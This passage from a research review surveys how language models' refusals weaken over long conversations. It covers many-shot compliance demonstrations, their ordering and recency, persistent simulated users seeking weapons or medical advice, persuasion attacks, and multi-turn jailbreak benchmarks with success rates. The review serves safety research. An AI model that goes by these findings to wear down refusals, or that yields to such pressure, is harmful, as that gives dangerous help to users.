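Far fewer examples of compliance still affected other recent models. Zhang and colleagues increased GPT-5.4's rate of harmful replies from 11% with no examples to 47% with twelve, and Gemini 3.5's from 19% to 51%. They had also altered the examples adversarially, and stronger alterations produced more harmful replies, so the compliance in the examples doesn't account for the whole increase.

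### Mixing harmless and harmful answers

If a transcript contains only harmful answers, researchers can't tell whether the model learns from it to do as the user asks or to do harmful things, because every example shows an assistant doing both. Dai and Patel separated the two by mixing controlled numbers of answers to harmless and harmful requests.

The researchers tested the open-weight models Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They presented the demonstrations as earlier turns of a conversation, followed by one of 1,404 harmful requests. They ran each request twice, with different demonstrations each time, and an automatic classifier judged whether each reply was a refusal.

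With no demonstrations, GPT-OSS complied with 10% of the requests, OLMo with 16%, Gemma with 22% and Llama with 34%. Because the test set includes many requests that a model would have answered anyway, the results show how the overall compliance rate changes rather than how often a model complies with a request it would have firmly refused.

Dai and Patel's three hypotheses differ in which demonstrations count: all of them equally (total-count), only the harmful ones (harmful-count), or both harmful and harmless ones with different effects (joint-count).

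One test of the total-count hypothesis fixed the total number of demonstrations, at values from 4 to 128, and raised the harmful share from zero to 100%. If the hypothesis were right, compliance would stay level, because the assistant in the transcript complies every time. But compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama, OLMo and Gemma. It hardly changed in GPT-OSS, though the small differences were statistically significant with 32 or more demonstrations.

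In a check that bears directly on priming, they rewrote the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same general sentence structure. A request for instructions to build a bomb, for example, became one for instructions to build a PC. The harmless versions did not weaken refusals nearly as much as the originals, which suggests that the sentence patterns of asking and answering were not the cause. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance still depended on how many of the demonstrations answered a harmful request.

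### How much harmless examples matter

To decide between the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel kept the number of harmful demonstrations fixed, added harmless ones, and fitted a logistic regression:

logit P = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

P is the probability of compliance with the final harmful request, and logit P is the logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P). N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and harmless demonstrations. If β₂ is zero, the harmless demonstrations do not affect compliance. If β₂ is negative, they strengthen refusals, and if it is positive, they weaken them.

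Because the formula uses logarithms, each further demonstration counts for less than the one before. Raising both sides to a power of e shows this more clearly:

P/(1 − P) = e^β₀ · (N_h + 1)^β₁ · (N_b + 1)^β₂

Going from 0 to 31 harmless demonstrations raises N_b + 1 from 1 to 32, so the odds change by a factor of 32^β₂. For Llama that is 32^(−0.178), or about 0.54. This assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice in such regressions, because Dai and Patel do not state the base. The last column of the table shows the result for a model that would comply half the time without the harmless demonstrations.

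| Model | β₂ | Change in odds from 31 harmless demonstrations | A 50% compliance rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | × 0.54 | 35% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | × 0.50 | 33% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | × 1.12 | 53% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B before preference training | +0.092 | × 1.38 | 58% |

A cooperative history did not generally make the four finished models refuse less. GPT-OSS refused slightly less, but its usual compliance rate is about 10%, so a factor of 1.12 adds only one percentage point. The regression uses about 42,000 replies to the same 1,404 requests, so it can detect effects too small to matter much in practice.

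Dai and Patel suggest that harmless demonstrations cue Llama and Gemma to act as the helpful and harmless assistant they are supposed to be. When 48 of 64 demonstrations were harmless, Llama complied with harmful requests 10.5 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations, even though the other 16 showed an assistant answering harmful requests.

The distance between the harmful demonstrations and the final request doesn't explain this result, because the harmless demonstrations came first by default and adding more of them didn't increase that distance.

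However, every context in the regression contained 8, 16 or 32 harmful demonstrations. The coefficients therefore describe the effect of harmless exchanges in a context that already includes harmful ones, which differs from a chat that has been friendly and harmless throughout. The tests with a fixed total number of demonstrations did include contexts with no harmful ones. In the three models that responded clearly, compliance generally rose as the harmful share increased from zero.

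Zhang and colleagues report a similar result for a fifth model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which gave harmful replies 38% of the time after four harmful text demonstrations and 34% when the context also held four benign ones. However, their description of safe demonstrations includes refusals, and refusals in the transcript might well produce more refusals.

### When harmless text did weaken refusals

Kim and colleagues reached a nearly opposite conclusion, that the length of the context matters most and its content matters little. They filled the contexts of Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens of harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, ordinary prose or meaningless dummy text, and then made one of 50 clearly harmful requests. In the Llama models, harmless and meaningless text raised attack success as much as harmful exchanges did, and sometimes more.

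If that were true of conversations in general, we could explain weaker refusals without entrainment or a record of concessions. But their main experiments also opened with a malicious instruction. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. The filler may have made the models less able to resist the malicious instruction without making them willing to help by itself.

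Harmless demonstrations also lengthened the context in Dai and Patel's experiments, but Llama-3.1-8B refused more, so length alone can't explain weaker refusals, at least at the lengths they tried. They capped each demonstration at 2,000 characters, so their 128-demonstration contexts were very roughly half as long as Kim and colleagues' longest. Both results could hold if refusals become unreliable only when a context is extremely long or already contains an instruction to misbehave.

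### What preference training changed

The last row of the table comes from an earlier checkpoint of the same OLMo model, one of the copies that its developers saved during training and released. Dai and Patel tested three of these checkpoints. The first had been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Harmless demonstrations made this checkpoint more likely to answer harmful requests.

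The next checkpoint came after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of replies to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. At this checkpoint, β₂ fell from +0.092 to −0.011, which is not significantly different from zero. It was almost unchanged, at −0.012, after a final round of reinforcement learning.

A model's general tendency to cooperate can extend to harmful requests, and further training can remove this effect. After a run of ordinary helpful answers, the OLMo checkpoint before DPO was more likely to give a harmful answer, which partly fits the priming explanation. But most people use models that have also been through later training, and in those the effect was absent, reversed or very small.

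Dai and Patel call preference optimisation the critical stage, but they had only one series of checkpoints, and the new training data could have mattered as much as the new method. They also leave open whether the model came to represent cooperation and harmful compliance separately.

An experiment by Arora and colleagues gives some reason to think the training method matters. They trained small models on text from five artificial sources, then trained them further to favour one source. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mostly changed the probabilities a model assigned to the five sources. DPO also changed its predictions within each source, including the favoured one. These models were tiny and had nothing to refuse, so the experiment shows only that the two methods can change a model in different ways.

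Even after preference training, the finished OLMo model complied more often as the share of harmful demonstrations increased. This fits the earlier finding by Anil and colleagues that reinforcement learning based on preferences made harmful replies less likely at the start but did not slow the rise in their likelihood as demonstrations accumulated.

### Copying the form of an answer

Dai and Patel also tested whether models that copy the wording of the demonstrations copy the compliance too. Every reply in the demonstrations began with the same neutral label in some runs and with a cheerful offer to help in others. Half of the 64 demonstrations were harmful.

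Llama began 86.9% of its refusals with the neutral label. It began 51.5% of them with the offer to help, which it copied before declining. Gemma used the offer in 52.1% of its compliant replies but in only 0.1% of its refusals.

The mix of demonstrations also affected compliance more than it affected label copying. As the harmful share rose from 25% to 75%, Llama copied the neutral label 86% to 92% of the time. In matching runs without a fixed opening, its compliance rose from 10.5 points below its rate with no history to 17 points above it.

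This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can match earlier wording closely without giving up its refusals. Such a model resembles the assistant that writes "the shared notes, as you call them, are still Tom's private messages". How much of the user's wording a model like Llama has adopted would poorly predict whether it is about to comply.

Wording and compliance were still somewhat related. All four models copied the opening more often when they complied than when they refused. Compared with demonstrations without a fixed opening, the cheerful offer raised compliance by 9 to 16 percentage points in Llama and OLMo, lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma, and had no effect in GPT-OSS.

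Priming predicts the increase in Llama and OLMo, because the demonstrations made the opening words of an answer more probable. In-context learning can also explain it, since an assistant that cheerfully agrees to a harmful request gives stronger evidence that it is willing to comply. Gemma's result fits neither explanation well. Dai and Patel suggest that the repeated phrase may have made Gemma more cautious or disrupted the way it normally writes when it complies.

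### Why the last examples count most

The order of the demonstrations mattered in every model except GPT-OSS. With 32 harmless and 32 harmful demonstrations, compliance was highest when all the harmful ones came last. Putting them first lowered compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Mixing the two kinds gave results in between. Harmful demonstrations in the middle had about as little effect as those at the beginning, so compliance seems to depend on whether any of them are close to the final request.

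There were exceptions. When three-quarters of the demonstrations were harmful, Gemma complied slightly more often if the harmful ones alternated with the others (72.5%) than if they came last (68.3%). With so many harmful demonstrations, some were near the end in both orders.

Recency effects also occur outside refusals. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) tested every order of four examples on an ordinary language task with an older model, OPT-6.7B, and found that examples had more influence the later they came. The difference between the first and last positions was only about 2%.

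Priming predicts that recent examples will have more influence, while the plain Bayesian formula needs added assumptions to predict this, because the evidence from interchangeable exchanges adds up to the same total in any order. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models broadly followed Bayesian updates when they saw enough flips of a biased coin, so the Bayesian account works in a simple case. But in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) note that models often change their predictions when the same examples are reordered. They treat this as a measurable departure from the ideal and do not think it refutes the Bayesian account.

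One repair is to let old evidence fade. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) describes a model that discounts its earlier conclusion each time it sees something new. For the log odds of compliance, L, this amounts to

L_t = λL_{t−1} + e_t

where e_t is the evidence from the latest exchange and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.8, a demonstration followed by ten others keeps only about a tenth of its original weight (0.8^10). Harmful demonstrations at the end would then have a strong effect, alternating ones a weaker one, and those at the beginning or in the middle almost none. This is the order that Dai and Patel found.

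When applied to refusals, the repair also discounts the starting odds that safety training produced, so a long run of neutral exchanges would bring L towards zero, which means a 50% chance of compliance. Contrary to this prediction, Llama and Gemma became more likely to refuse after harmless demonstrations. To fit these results, the formula would have to leave the starting odds undiscounted or count each harmless exchange as evidence for refusing.

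A discount of 0.8 also gives almost no weight to demonstrations before the last twenty or so, yet Anil and colleagues found that harmful replies kept increasing as the number of demonstrations rose into the hundreds. With a discount of 0.98, old demonstrations would still matter, but those in the middle should have clearly more effect than those at the beginning, and Dai and Patel found almost no difference between the two positions. Together, the results suggest that a single fixed discount is too simple, although they don't contradict each other, since the two studies used different models.

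Taken alone, the recency effect therefore fits priming better than the plain Bayesian formula. The harmless rewrites point to in-context learning instead, because they kept the sentence patterns of the harmful requests but did not have the same effect. The idea that models learn what the assistant is willing to do, and give extra weight to its latest behaviour, fits both results better than either simple explanation.

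It could also explain why Chen and colleagues restored refusals with one example at the end, while Anil and colleagues achieved little by putting refusals at the start. Zhang and colleagues argue that the amount of evidence matters rather than its placement, but they tested this by spreading the same demonstrations over several turns, not by changing their order. The defence they devised inserts benign examples immediately before the final request, where recency would help those examples most.

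### From inserted examples to a real conversation

In all these experiments, researchers supply the assistant's earlier replies instead of having the tested model write them. The requests need not be related, and no user gradually renames or reframes anything. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about the effect of earlier compliance, but very little about entrainment between two partners. This is true even when the demonstrations appear as separate turns, as in Dai and Patel's work.

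Most of the twenty turns in Maya's conversation are harmless help with a meeting, which would do little to weaken refusals in the finished models that Dai and Patel tested, and might strengthen them. Before the final request, only the assistant's advice at turn 13 that everyone should read Tom's messages resembles a harmful demonstration. It is far milder than the demonstrations in the experiments, although it comes fairly late.

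The experiments also supply the first concession in the transcript, which is the hardest one to get. In a live chat, the model has to make that concession itself, while its refusals are still at full strength. If it refuses, the refusal stays in the conversation and makes a later concession less likely. A long run of harmful answers may therefore be very unlikely to start for an ordinary user.

However, gradual change could work in the user's favour. In a live conversation, they can escalate in small steps, so the model may never face the abrupt jump from harmless to harmful that these transcripts contain. Experiments with inserted demonstrations can't show which of these effects is stronger, because both occur only when the model writes its own side of the conversation.

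## Trials that track refusals turn by turn

Researchers who study refusals in live conversations usually have a second model play the user, because they need thousands of long conversations, too many to ask of people. Refusals decline most clearly in Salmani and Lewis's trials, where the user keeps pushing throughout. When the conversation is harmless, refusals often increase instead.

### Fifty replies to a persistent user

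Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. A copy of the model under test simulated the user and tried to get either specialised medical advice that a model should leave to a professional or information about building weapons.

In the short conversations, the assistant wrote two alternative replies to each message, and the simulated user wrote two responses to each reply. A single opening message therefore led to 2,048 versions of the assistant's sixth reply, and the researchers repeated this process ten times for each model and goal. In the long conversations, they followed single paths up to the assistant's 51st reply, because the number of branches doubles with every message. The table gives the share of replies that their classifier rated safe.

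| Model | Goal | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total fall in the rates had happened by the sixth reply, and the next 45 replies lowered them by only another 16 to 23 points.

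The starting rates are imprecise because each is based on only 20 first replies, two from each of ten repetitions. A model that gives 20 safe replies out of 20 could still have a true rate of about 86%. This imprecision hardly matters next to falls of 56 to 78 points. The choice of goals does matter, because all three models ended up 10 to 22 points safer on weapons than on medical advice, and two goals are too few to tell whether the subject or the particular opening message made the difference. Salmani and Lewis present their results as proof that such a decline can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is across harmful requests.

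The simulated user's messages grew milder over the same conversations, and from about the 15th to 20th reply onwards the classifier rated roughly half or more of them safe. Salmani and Lewis treat this only as a hint that the accumulated history matters. The 51st reply also answers a different message from the first, so the trial doesn't strictly show that a model would by the end answer a request it had refused at the start.

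Dai and Patel also tested GPT-OSS-20B, and its compliance hardly changed as they raised the share of harmful answers in the transcript. With a persistent user, the same model's rate of safe replies fell by 62 points on both goals. The two trials used different requests and judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a record of compliance isn't enough to explain the decline in this model. The live conversations also contained repeated requests, changes in how the user described them, and concessions in the model's own words.

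Salmani and Lewis had no comparison group in which the user chatted about something harmless for fifty turns, so they attribute the decline to sustained persistence and not to length alone. Pressure can have an effect of its own. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found across 126,000 conversations that classic principles of persuasion raised compliance in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

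The pressure can also arise without hostility. Pan (2026), a physician at the Mayo Clinic, argues that in long conversations about mental health, the main danger comes from the model's own attempts to comfort the user. A model trying to reassure someone may give guarantees or act as a professional, and a test that only checks for forbidden words in a single reply would miss this.

### A hundred rounds of harmless talk

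In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of conversation length without pressure. They recorded conversations of more than 100 rounds with seven models, including versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They cut each conversation at ten points, from before the first message to the end, and asked the same 450 test questions after each cut. Some questions were unsafe, and others only sounded unsafe, such as how to kill a Python script. Because the questions were the same at every point, differences between requests can't explain a change in the refusal rate.

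In some conversations the model was a plain assistant, and in others it was told to play one of eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat or the computer HAL 9000. The user either interviewed the character about its life and opinions or asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe.

At the start, the models playing characters answered more unsafe questions than the plain assistants did. Over the conversation they refused more of them and moved towards the plain assistants' level, both in interviews and in conversations about ordinary tasks. The type of conversation mattered more for harmless questions, which the models increasingly refused after interviews but not after ordinary tasks. It could also affect individual answers. After 102 rounds of interview, Gemma-3-27B, playing Lestat, refused to say what kind of drug crack is, but after 102 rounds of ordinary tasks it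 explained the drug's effects and dangers.

So a hundred rounds of conversation can strengthen refusals if an instruction to play a character had weakened them at the start. The result is weaker evidence about plain assistants, because they had no character instruction whose effect could fade. But their refusals can't have collapsed, because the models playing characters became safer as they behaved more like the plain assistants.

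The longest conversations reached 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, depending on the model. Kim and colleagues had found that harmless text of similar length made attacks on Llama models more successful, but their main experiments opened with a malicious instruction. Playing a vampire is a much weaker reason to answer a harmful question than such an instruction, and perhaps a model drops the role more easily.

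Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the number of word patterns distinguishing the characters from the plain assistants fell by 41% between the first and last rounds. Priming and in-context learning don't easily explain this decline. By the hundredth round of an interview, the transcript contains about a hundred replies that the model wrote as Lestat, which should make another reply in the same voice more likely. The characters did last longer in the interviews than in the conversations about ordinary tasks, so earlier replies probably had some effect, but not enough to keep the model from moving back toward its trained default.

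In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) found that tone similarly returned to the default. With a language model's help, they wrote 100 scripts of 100 user messages each and ran them on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered every script three times, once normally, once with instructions to be sarcastic and once with instructions to be cold. A language model then scored all 90,000 replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as harmfulness and empathy.

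The table gives the average distance between a model's instructed style and its normal style, measured on the scales where the two should differ most. These scales are harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness for sarcasm, and empathy and human-likeness for coldness.

| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
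| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini lost more than half of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of its own. All three lost some of their coldness. The return to their usual tone was stronger in conversations about money, medicine and mental health than in those about entertainment.

The study's design limits what it can explain in two ways. The software used a sliding window, which drops old text as a conversation grows, so a model's hundredth reply was based on only part of the conversation. The turn-by-turn results also concern tone, not refusals. In a separate test, Reani and colleagues told the models to behave in a deliberately harmful way. GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the instruction in all 100 trials, while Gemini followed it in all 100. The strength of a provider's default can evidently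 differ from one behavior to another.

In these results, the models moved back towards their trained character over a hundred rounds of ordinary talk. Persona drift could therefore explain weakening refusals only if something in the conversation kept pushing the model away from that character, strongly enough to overcome its tendency to return.

### When the user pushes against the default

A model can also keep to its default when the user pushes the other way. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) staged ten-turn conversations about dilemmas with two defensible sides. One set put independence against security, and another put concern for everyone's welfare against personal power. Gemma 4 played the user and argued for one of the values. Qwen3-14B or one of two Llama 3.1 models played the assistant. The researchers steered the assistant towards the same value or the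 opposite one, through either its instructions or its internal activations.

Without steering, all three assistants favoured independence and concern for others. When the user and assistant pushed for opposing values, the side that matched the assistant's original preference usually prevailed. Steering that seemed to work in the first few turns often faded or reversed by the tenth.

The strength of the original preference also mattered. When only the user took a side, the assistants tended to follow. A user who argued for power could overturn the assistants' fairly mild preference for concern for others. A user who argued for security weakened the assistants' stronger preference for independence but didn't overturn it.

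If refusals work the same way, firmly trained ones should survive pressure that breaks weaker ones. The differences between topics fit this prediction. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had one leading model try over five turns to persuade another to write essays against established facts. The second model almost never wrote an essay denying the Holocaust, but it wrote essays defending creationism much more readily, sometimes at the first request.

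The comparison with values is imperfect. In Liscio and colleagues' dilemmas, it was clear which value a model favoured before the user spoke. But developers train models both to refuse harmful requests and to help people, so when a persistent user presents a harmful request as reasonable, either refusing or helping could count as the default.

### Whether the decline levels off

If a default keeps pulling a model back, drift may stop at some level instead of growing for as long as the conversation lasts. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, looked for such a level by comparing smaller models with GPT-4.1 as both read the same conversation. Their measure was

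D_t = D_KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

where q_t and p_t are the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1 assign to possible next tokens at turn t. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

In conversations of about ten turns, D_t mostly fluctuated around a steady level. To estimate that level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the changes from one turn to the next:

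D_{t+1} − D_t = a + bD_t

If b is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink at the next turn. The expected change is zero at D* = −a/b, so D_t should settle near that value. For Llama-3.1-8B, restating the goal partway through the conversation lowered D* from 20.4 to 17.6 but didn't remove the drift.

A negative b is weaker evidence of a restoring force than it seems, because random measurement error would also make b negative. An accidentally high value is usually followed by a lower one. Ten turns are also too few to rule out a slow decline over fifty. The models also had nothing to refuse, since in one set of tests they edited text under conflicting instructions, and in another they played customers who wanted to book flights or buy products.

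The idea of a steady level is still useful for thinking about refusals. Let s_t be the share of safe replies at reply t. Let c be the chance that a model slips into an unsafe reply straight after a safe one, and r the chance that it recovers with a safe reply straight after an unsafe one. Then

s_{t+1} = (1 − c)s_t + r(1 − s_t)

and the share settles at s* = r/(r + c).

If c is 15%, r is 6% and 96% of first replies are safe, the formula gives 49% safe replies at the sixth reply and 29% at the 51st. The averages across Salmani and Lewis's three models and two goals are 49% and 31%. The match doesn't prove much, since it is easy to choose two numbers that fit two averages. But it shows that a steep fall followed by a shallow one can occur without the model becoming steadily less cautious. In this calculation, the chance of slipping after a safe reply is the same at the 50th reply as at the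 second, and the share of safe replies falls because an unsafe reply is usually followed by another.

That would fit the consistency explanation and leave little for gradual convergence in wording to explain. However, the calculated share barely changes after about twenty replies, whereas Salmani and Lewis describe a further decline near the end of their long conversations. If that late decline is real, something must still be accumulating at that point.

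Researchers could determine whether refusals weaken by measuring c and r at each stage of a conversation. If c rises with the number of turns, refusals are weakening. If c stays constant and r is low, the model has trouble recovering once it has given way, but it isn't becoming easier to persuade. Salmani and Lewis recommend that evaluations record both the time to the first unsafe reply and the recovery after a partial concession, which would supply much of this information.

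### More conversation or more tries?

Many trials stop at the first harmful answer or report only whether a conversation contained one, so longer conversations can raise the measured failure rate even if the model's refusals don't weaken.

In the essay experiments, Nogueira and colleagues recorded when each of 540 conversations first produced an essay. About 6% had produced one by the end of the first turn, 22% by the end of the second and 26% by the end of the third. The fourth and fifth turns together added only about two points. Among conversations that had not yet produced an essay, about 17% did so at the second turn, 5% at the third and 3% over the last two combined.

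Those percentages should have risen if the models' refusals had been weakening from turn to turn. They fell partly because the conversations on easy topics had already produced an essay, which left mostly the difficult ones. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that firm refusals would probably also hold over ten or more turns. Their results don't contradict those of Salmani and Lewis, who kept counting after the first unsafe reply and so included whatever harm a model's own concession did to its later replies.

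*SAGE*, an evaluation of somewhat older models, also leaves little for weakening to explain. In *SAGE* (2025), the overall rate of unsafe results was 5.7% in tests of up to five turns and 7.9% in tests of up to seven. If these rates count conversations with at least one unsafe reply, a constant risk per turn would predict exactly that increase:

1 − (1 − 0.057)^(7/5) ≈ 0.079

The Phi-3 models did worse, with their rate rising from 6.6% to 11.5% when a constant risk would have raised it to only 9.1%. They also refused more often in the longer tests, because they tended to refuse early in a conversation and comply later. The overall figure may therefore hide real weakening in this family of models.

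Repeated attempts can succeed even when the model remembers none of the earlier ones. In *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026), an automated persuader tried to make DeepSeek-Chat accept false facts about 50 subjects, with eight separate attempts on each. At least one attempt succeeded for 96% of the subjects. If all subjects were equally easy, a success rate of about 33% per attempt would be enough to produce that result. The paper attributes the attempts' success to the absence of "refusal inertia", its term for the effect of a model drawing on its earlier refusals. That is plausible, but attempts without memory can't show how much an earlier refusal would have helped the model resist.

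The same arithmetic applies to some commercial test results. Cisco, the networking company, obtained harmful replies from Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.2% of single-message attacks and 11.2% of multi-turn ones. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 2.7% and 24.7%. If every request were equally likely to succeed, about five independent single messages would match the multi-turn result for Claude, and about ten for GPT-5.4. In practice some requests almost never succeed even after many attempts, so matching the multi-turn results by repetition would probably take more messages than that. The conversation may well have raised the success rate, but the two percentages alone aren't enough to determine by how much.

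*MT-JailBench* measured the effect of the search budget more directly by running five published multi-turn methods on 159 harmful requests, first with up to 50 exchanges each and then with at most ten and no fresh starts. It also checked how many successes remained when three automatic judges all had to agree. The table gives the range of success rates across the five methods for two of the target models.

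| Conditions | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original budget, each method's own judge | 65% to 93% | 24% to 81% |
| Smaller budget, each method's own judge | 31% to 81% | 15% to 65% |
| Smaller budget, three judges agree | 18% to 67% | 8% to 25% |

The smaller budget cut one method's success rate against GPT-5 from 81% to 46% but left another's at about 24%. Stricter judging sometimes lowered success rates even more. With the original budget, requiring all three judges to agree cut a third method's rate from 71% to 12%. Extra attempts and lenient scoring therefore account for a good part of the reported success of multi-turn attacks.

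The remainder is still substantial, especially for GPT-4o. But every method in the comparison used several turns, so the results don't show how much a single message would have achieved with the same budget. Fresh starts also remove the model's earlier refusals from the transcript, while a user who stays in one chat has to continue with those refusals still there.

*MultiBreak* raises a different problem, selection. The benchmark reports success within a stated number of tries, including a single try, which deals with the simplest form of the budget problem. However, its creators built it by keeping attacks that had already worked on a set of models. This makes it a demanding test of safety, but its success rates don't measure how often refusals weaken in conversations that weren't selected for success.

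### Wording and refusals in the same conversation

None of these trials measures both how much of the user's wording an assistant adopts and whether it refuses. Luz de Araujo and colleagues came closest. They tracked a model's style and its refusals over a hundred rounds, and both moved back towards the default. But the style they measured was an assigned character's, not the user's.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied convergence between conversation partners. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model arguing for the proposal and the other against it. As a baseline, they also had each model debate a copy of itself. When paired with a different model, many models moved towards their partner's writing style, though to different degrees. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1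 nano was especially easy to influence.

The models in those debates had no harmful request to refuse, so the experiment can't show whether convergence is linked to compliance. It does show a problem with counting shared words in Salmani and Lewis's conversations, where the simulated user and the assistant were the same model. Ko and Geiping found that a model talking to a copy of itself tends to settle into a style typical of that model, even when neither copy has a side to defend. Two copies could therefore grow more alike by returning to the same habits, without either adopting the other's wording.

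A better trial would have a different model play the user and give it distinctive terms for what it wants. After each reply, the researchers would count how many of those terms the assistant had adopted. They would also put the same harmful request to a copy of the conversation so far, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did with their test questions, and record whether the assistant refused. They could then check whether assistants that adopted more of the user's terms were more likely to comply a few turns later than assistants that had adopted fewer after the same number of turns and concessions.

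Even a clear link between entrainment and weaker refusals would not show which influences the other. An assistant may repeat a user's phrase because it is already likely to comply with the user.

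## Experiments that change the conversation history or the order of requests

A model that refuses early in a conversation is less likely to comply later. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues saw attack success fall from 54.7% to 6.6% when the first reply was a refusal. The first refusal may have made later ones more likely, but models also tend to refuse the worst requests from the start and keep refusing them, which could produce the same figures even if no reply influenced the next.

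Experimenters can separate these explanations by editing only the assistant's side of a transcript and having the model answer the final request again. That request is equally harmful in both versions, so any difference beyond chance comes from the edit. The method can't show how a real user would have reacted to the new replies, because the user's messages stay the same.

### Replacing the assistant's earlier replies

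Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, made this edit on a large scale. They gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, tasks such as writing code, solving maths problems and querying a database. A simulated user revealed each task piece by piece over several turns. On a scale from 0 to 1, all five models scored 0.14 to 0.22 lower than when they received the whole task at once.

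For 2,973 of these conversations, the researchers replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the final message again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. Because this edit also shortened the transcript, they compared it in 264 conversations with a version that repeated "Acknowledged" to match the word count of each original reply. The score rose by almost the same amount in the two versions (0.069 and 0.068), so the shorter transcript probably didn't cause the increase.

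The small average gain combines larger gains and losses. On tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, the edit made 303 of 595 failed conversations succeed, but it also made 195 of 1,329 successful ones fail. It helped most on tasks that involved calling software functions (+0.223) and hurt performance on coding tasks (−0.133), perhaps because a model needs to see its earlier draft. DeepSeek V3.2 did clearly worse without its earlier replies, while the other four models did better.

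Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit improved the final score, but they tried about six edits per conversation, which inflates that figure. Of the individual edits, 31.5% improved the score, 57.6% didn't change it and 10.8% made it worse. Choosing conversations that had gone badly also favoured improvement, since an answer already marked wrong can't get worse.

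The researchers got a fairer estimate by rerunning 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and comparing each edited version with a fresh run of the unedited one. The edits still raised the score by 0.085 on average. Of the 219 edits, 57 helped and 35 did harm. Individual replies can therefore affect the outcome, though less often than the figure of 63.7% suggests.

The benefit of editing a reply did not depend on how far that reply was from the final message. Dai and Patel, by contrast, found that examples of harmful compliance had the most effect just before the final request, and priming should also fade with distance. But the model rewrote all its replies after the edited one, so an early edit could change many later replies, which might hide any fading.

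### Deleted and planted replies

Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, found a more consistent benefit from removing earlier replies. They showed models frames from a video and gave one clue per turn to, for example, an object the models had to identify. The frames stayed in the transcript throughout. Deleting the earlier replies made all six tested models more accurate, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Masking the replies, which hides them from the model but keeps the remaining text in its original position, worked about as well.

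They also inserted wrong guesses into the assistant's earlier turns. This lowered accuracy in every model tested, by 2.2 points in GPT-4.1 and 28.9 points in Qwen3-VL-8B.

The models seem to have relied less on the video when they could see their earlier replies. To test this, the researchers greyed out either the frames that showed the relevant events or the same number of other frames. When the models had received all the clues at once, greying out the relevant frames lowered accuracy by 15.0 points more than greying out the others. In a conversation, the difference was 5.7 points, and deleting the earlier replies raised it to 13.7.

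Replacing each earlier reply with "Noted." helped four of the six models, but Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy fell from 20.8% to 7.9%. In 2,126 of 3,218 conversations, it answered the final question with "Noted." too. Priming predicts this copying, and here it did change the outcome. A seemingly neutral placeholder may therefore not be neutral for every model.

Both studies measured task performance, not refusals. Earlier replies in the video conversations hurt performance partly because they contained wrong guesses. In a conversation about a harmful request, the model's earlier replies may contain both refusals and concessions, so deleting them all could make the model more or less likely to refuse, depending on which had more influence.

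### The same edit with requests that models may refuse

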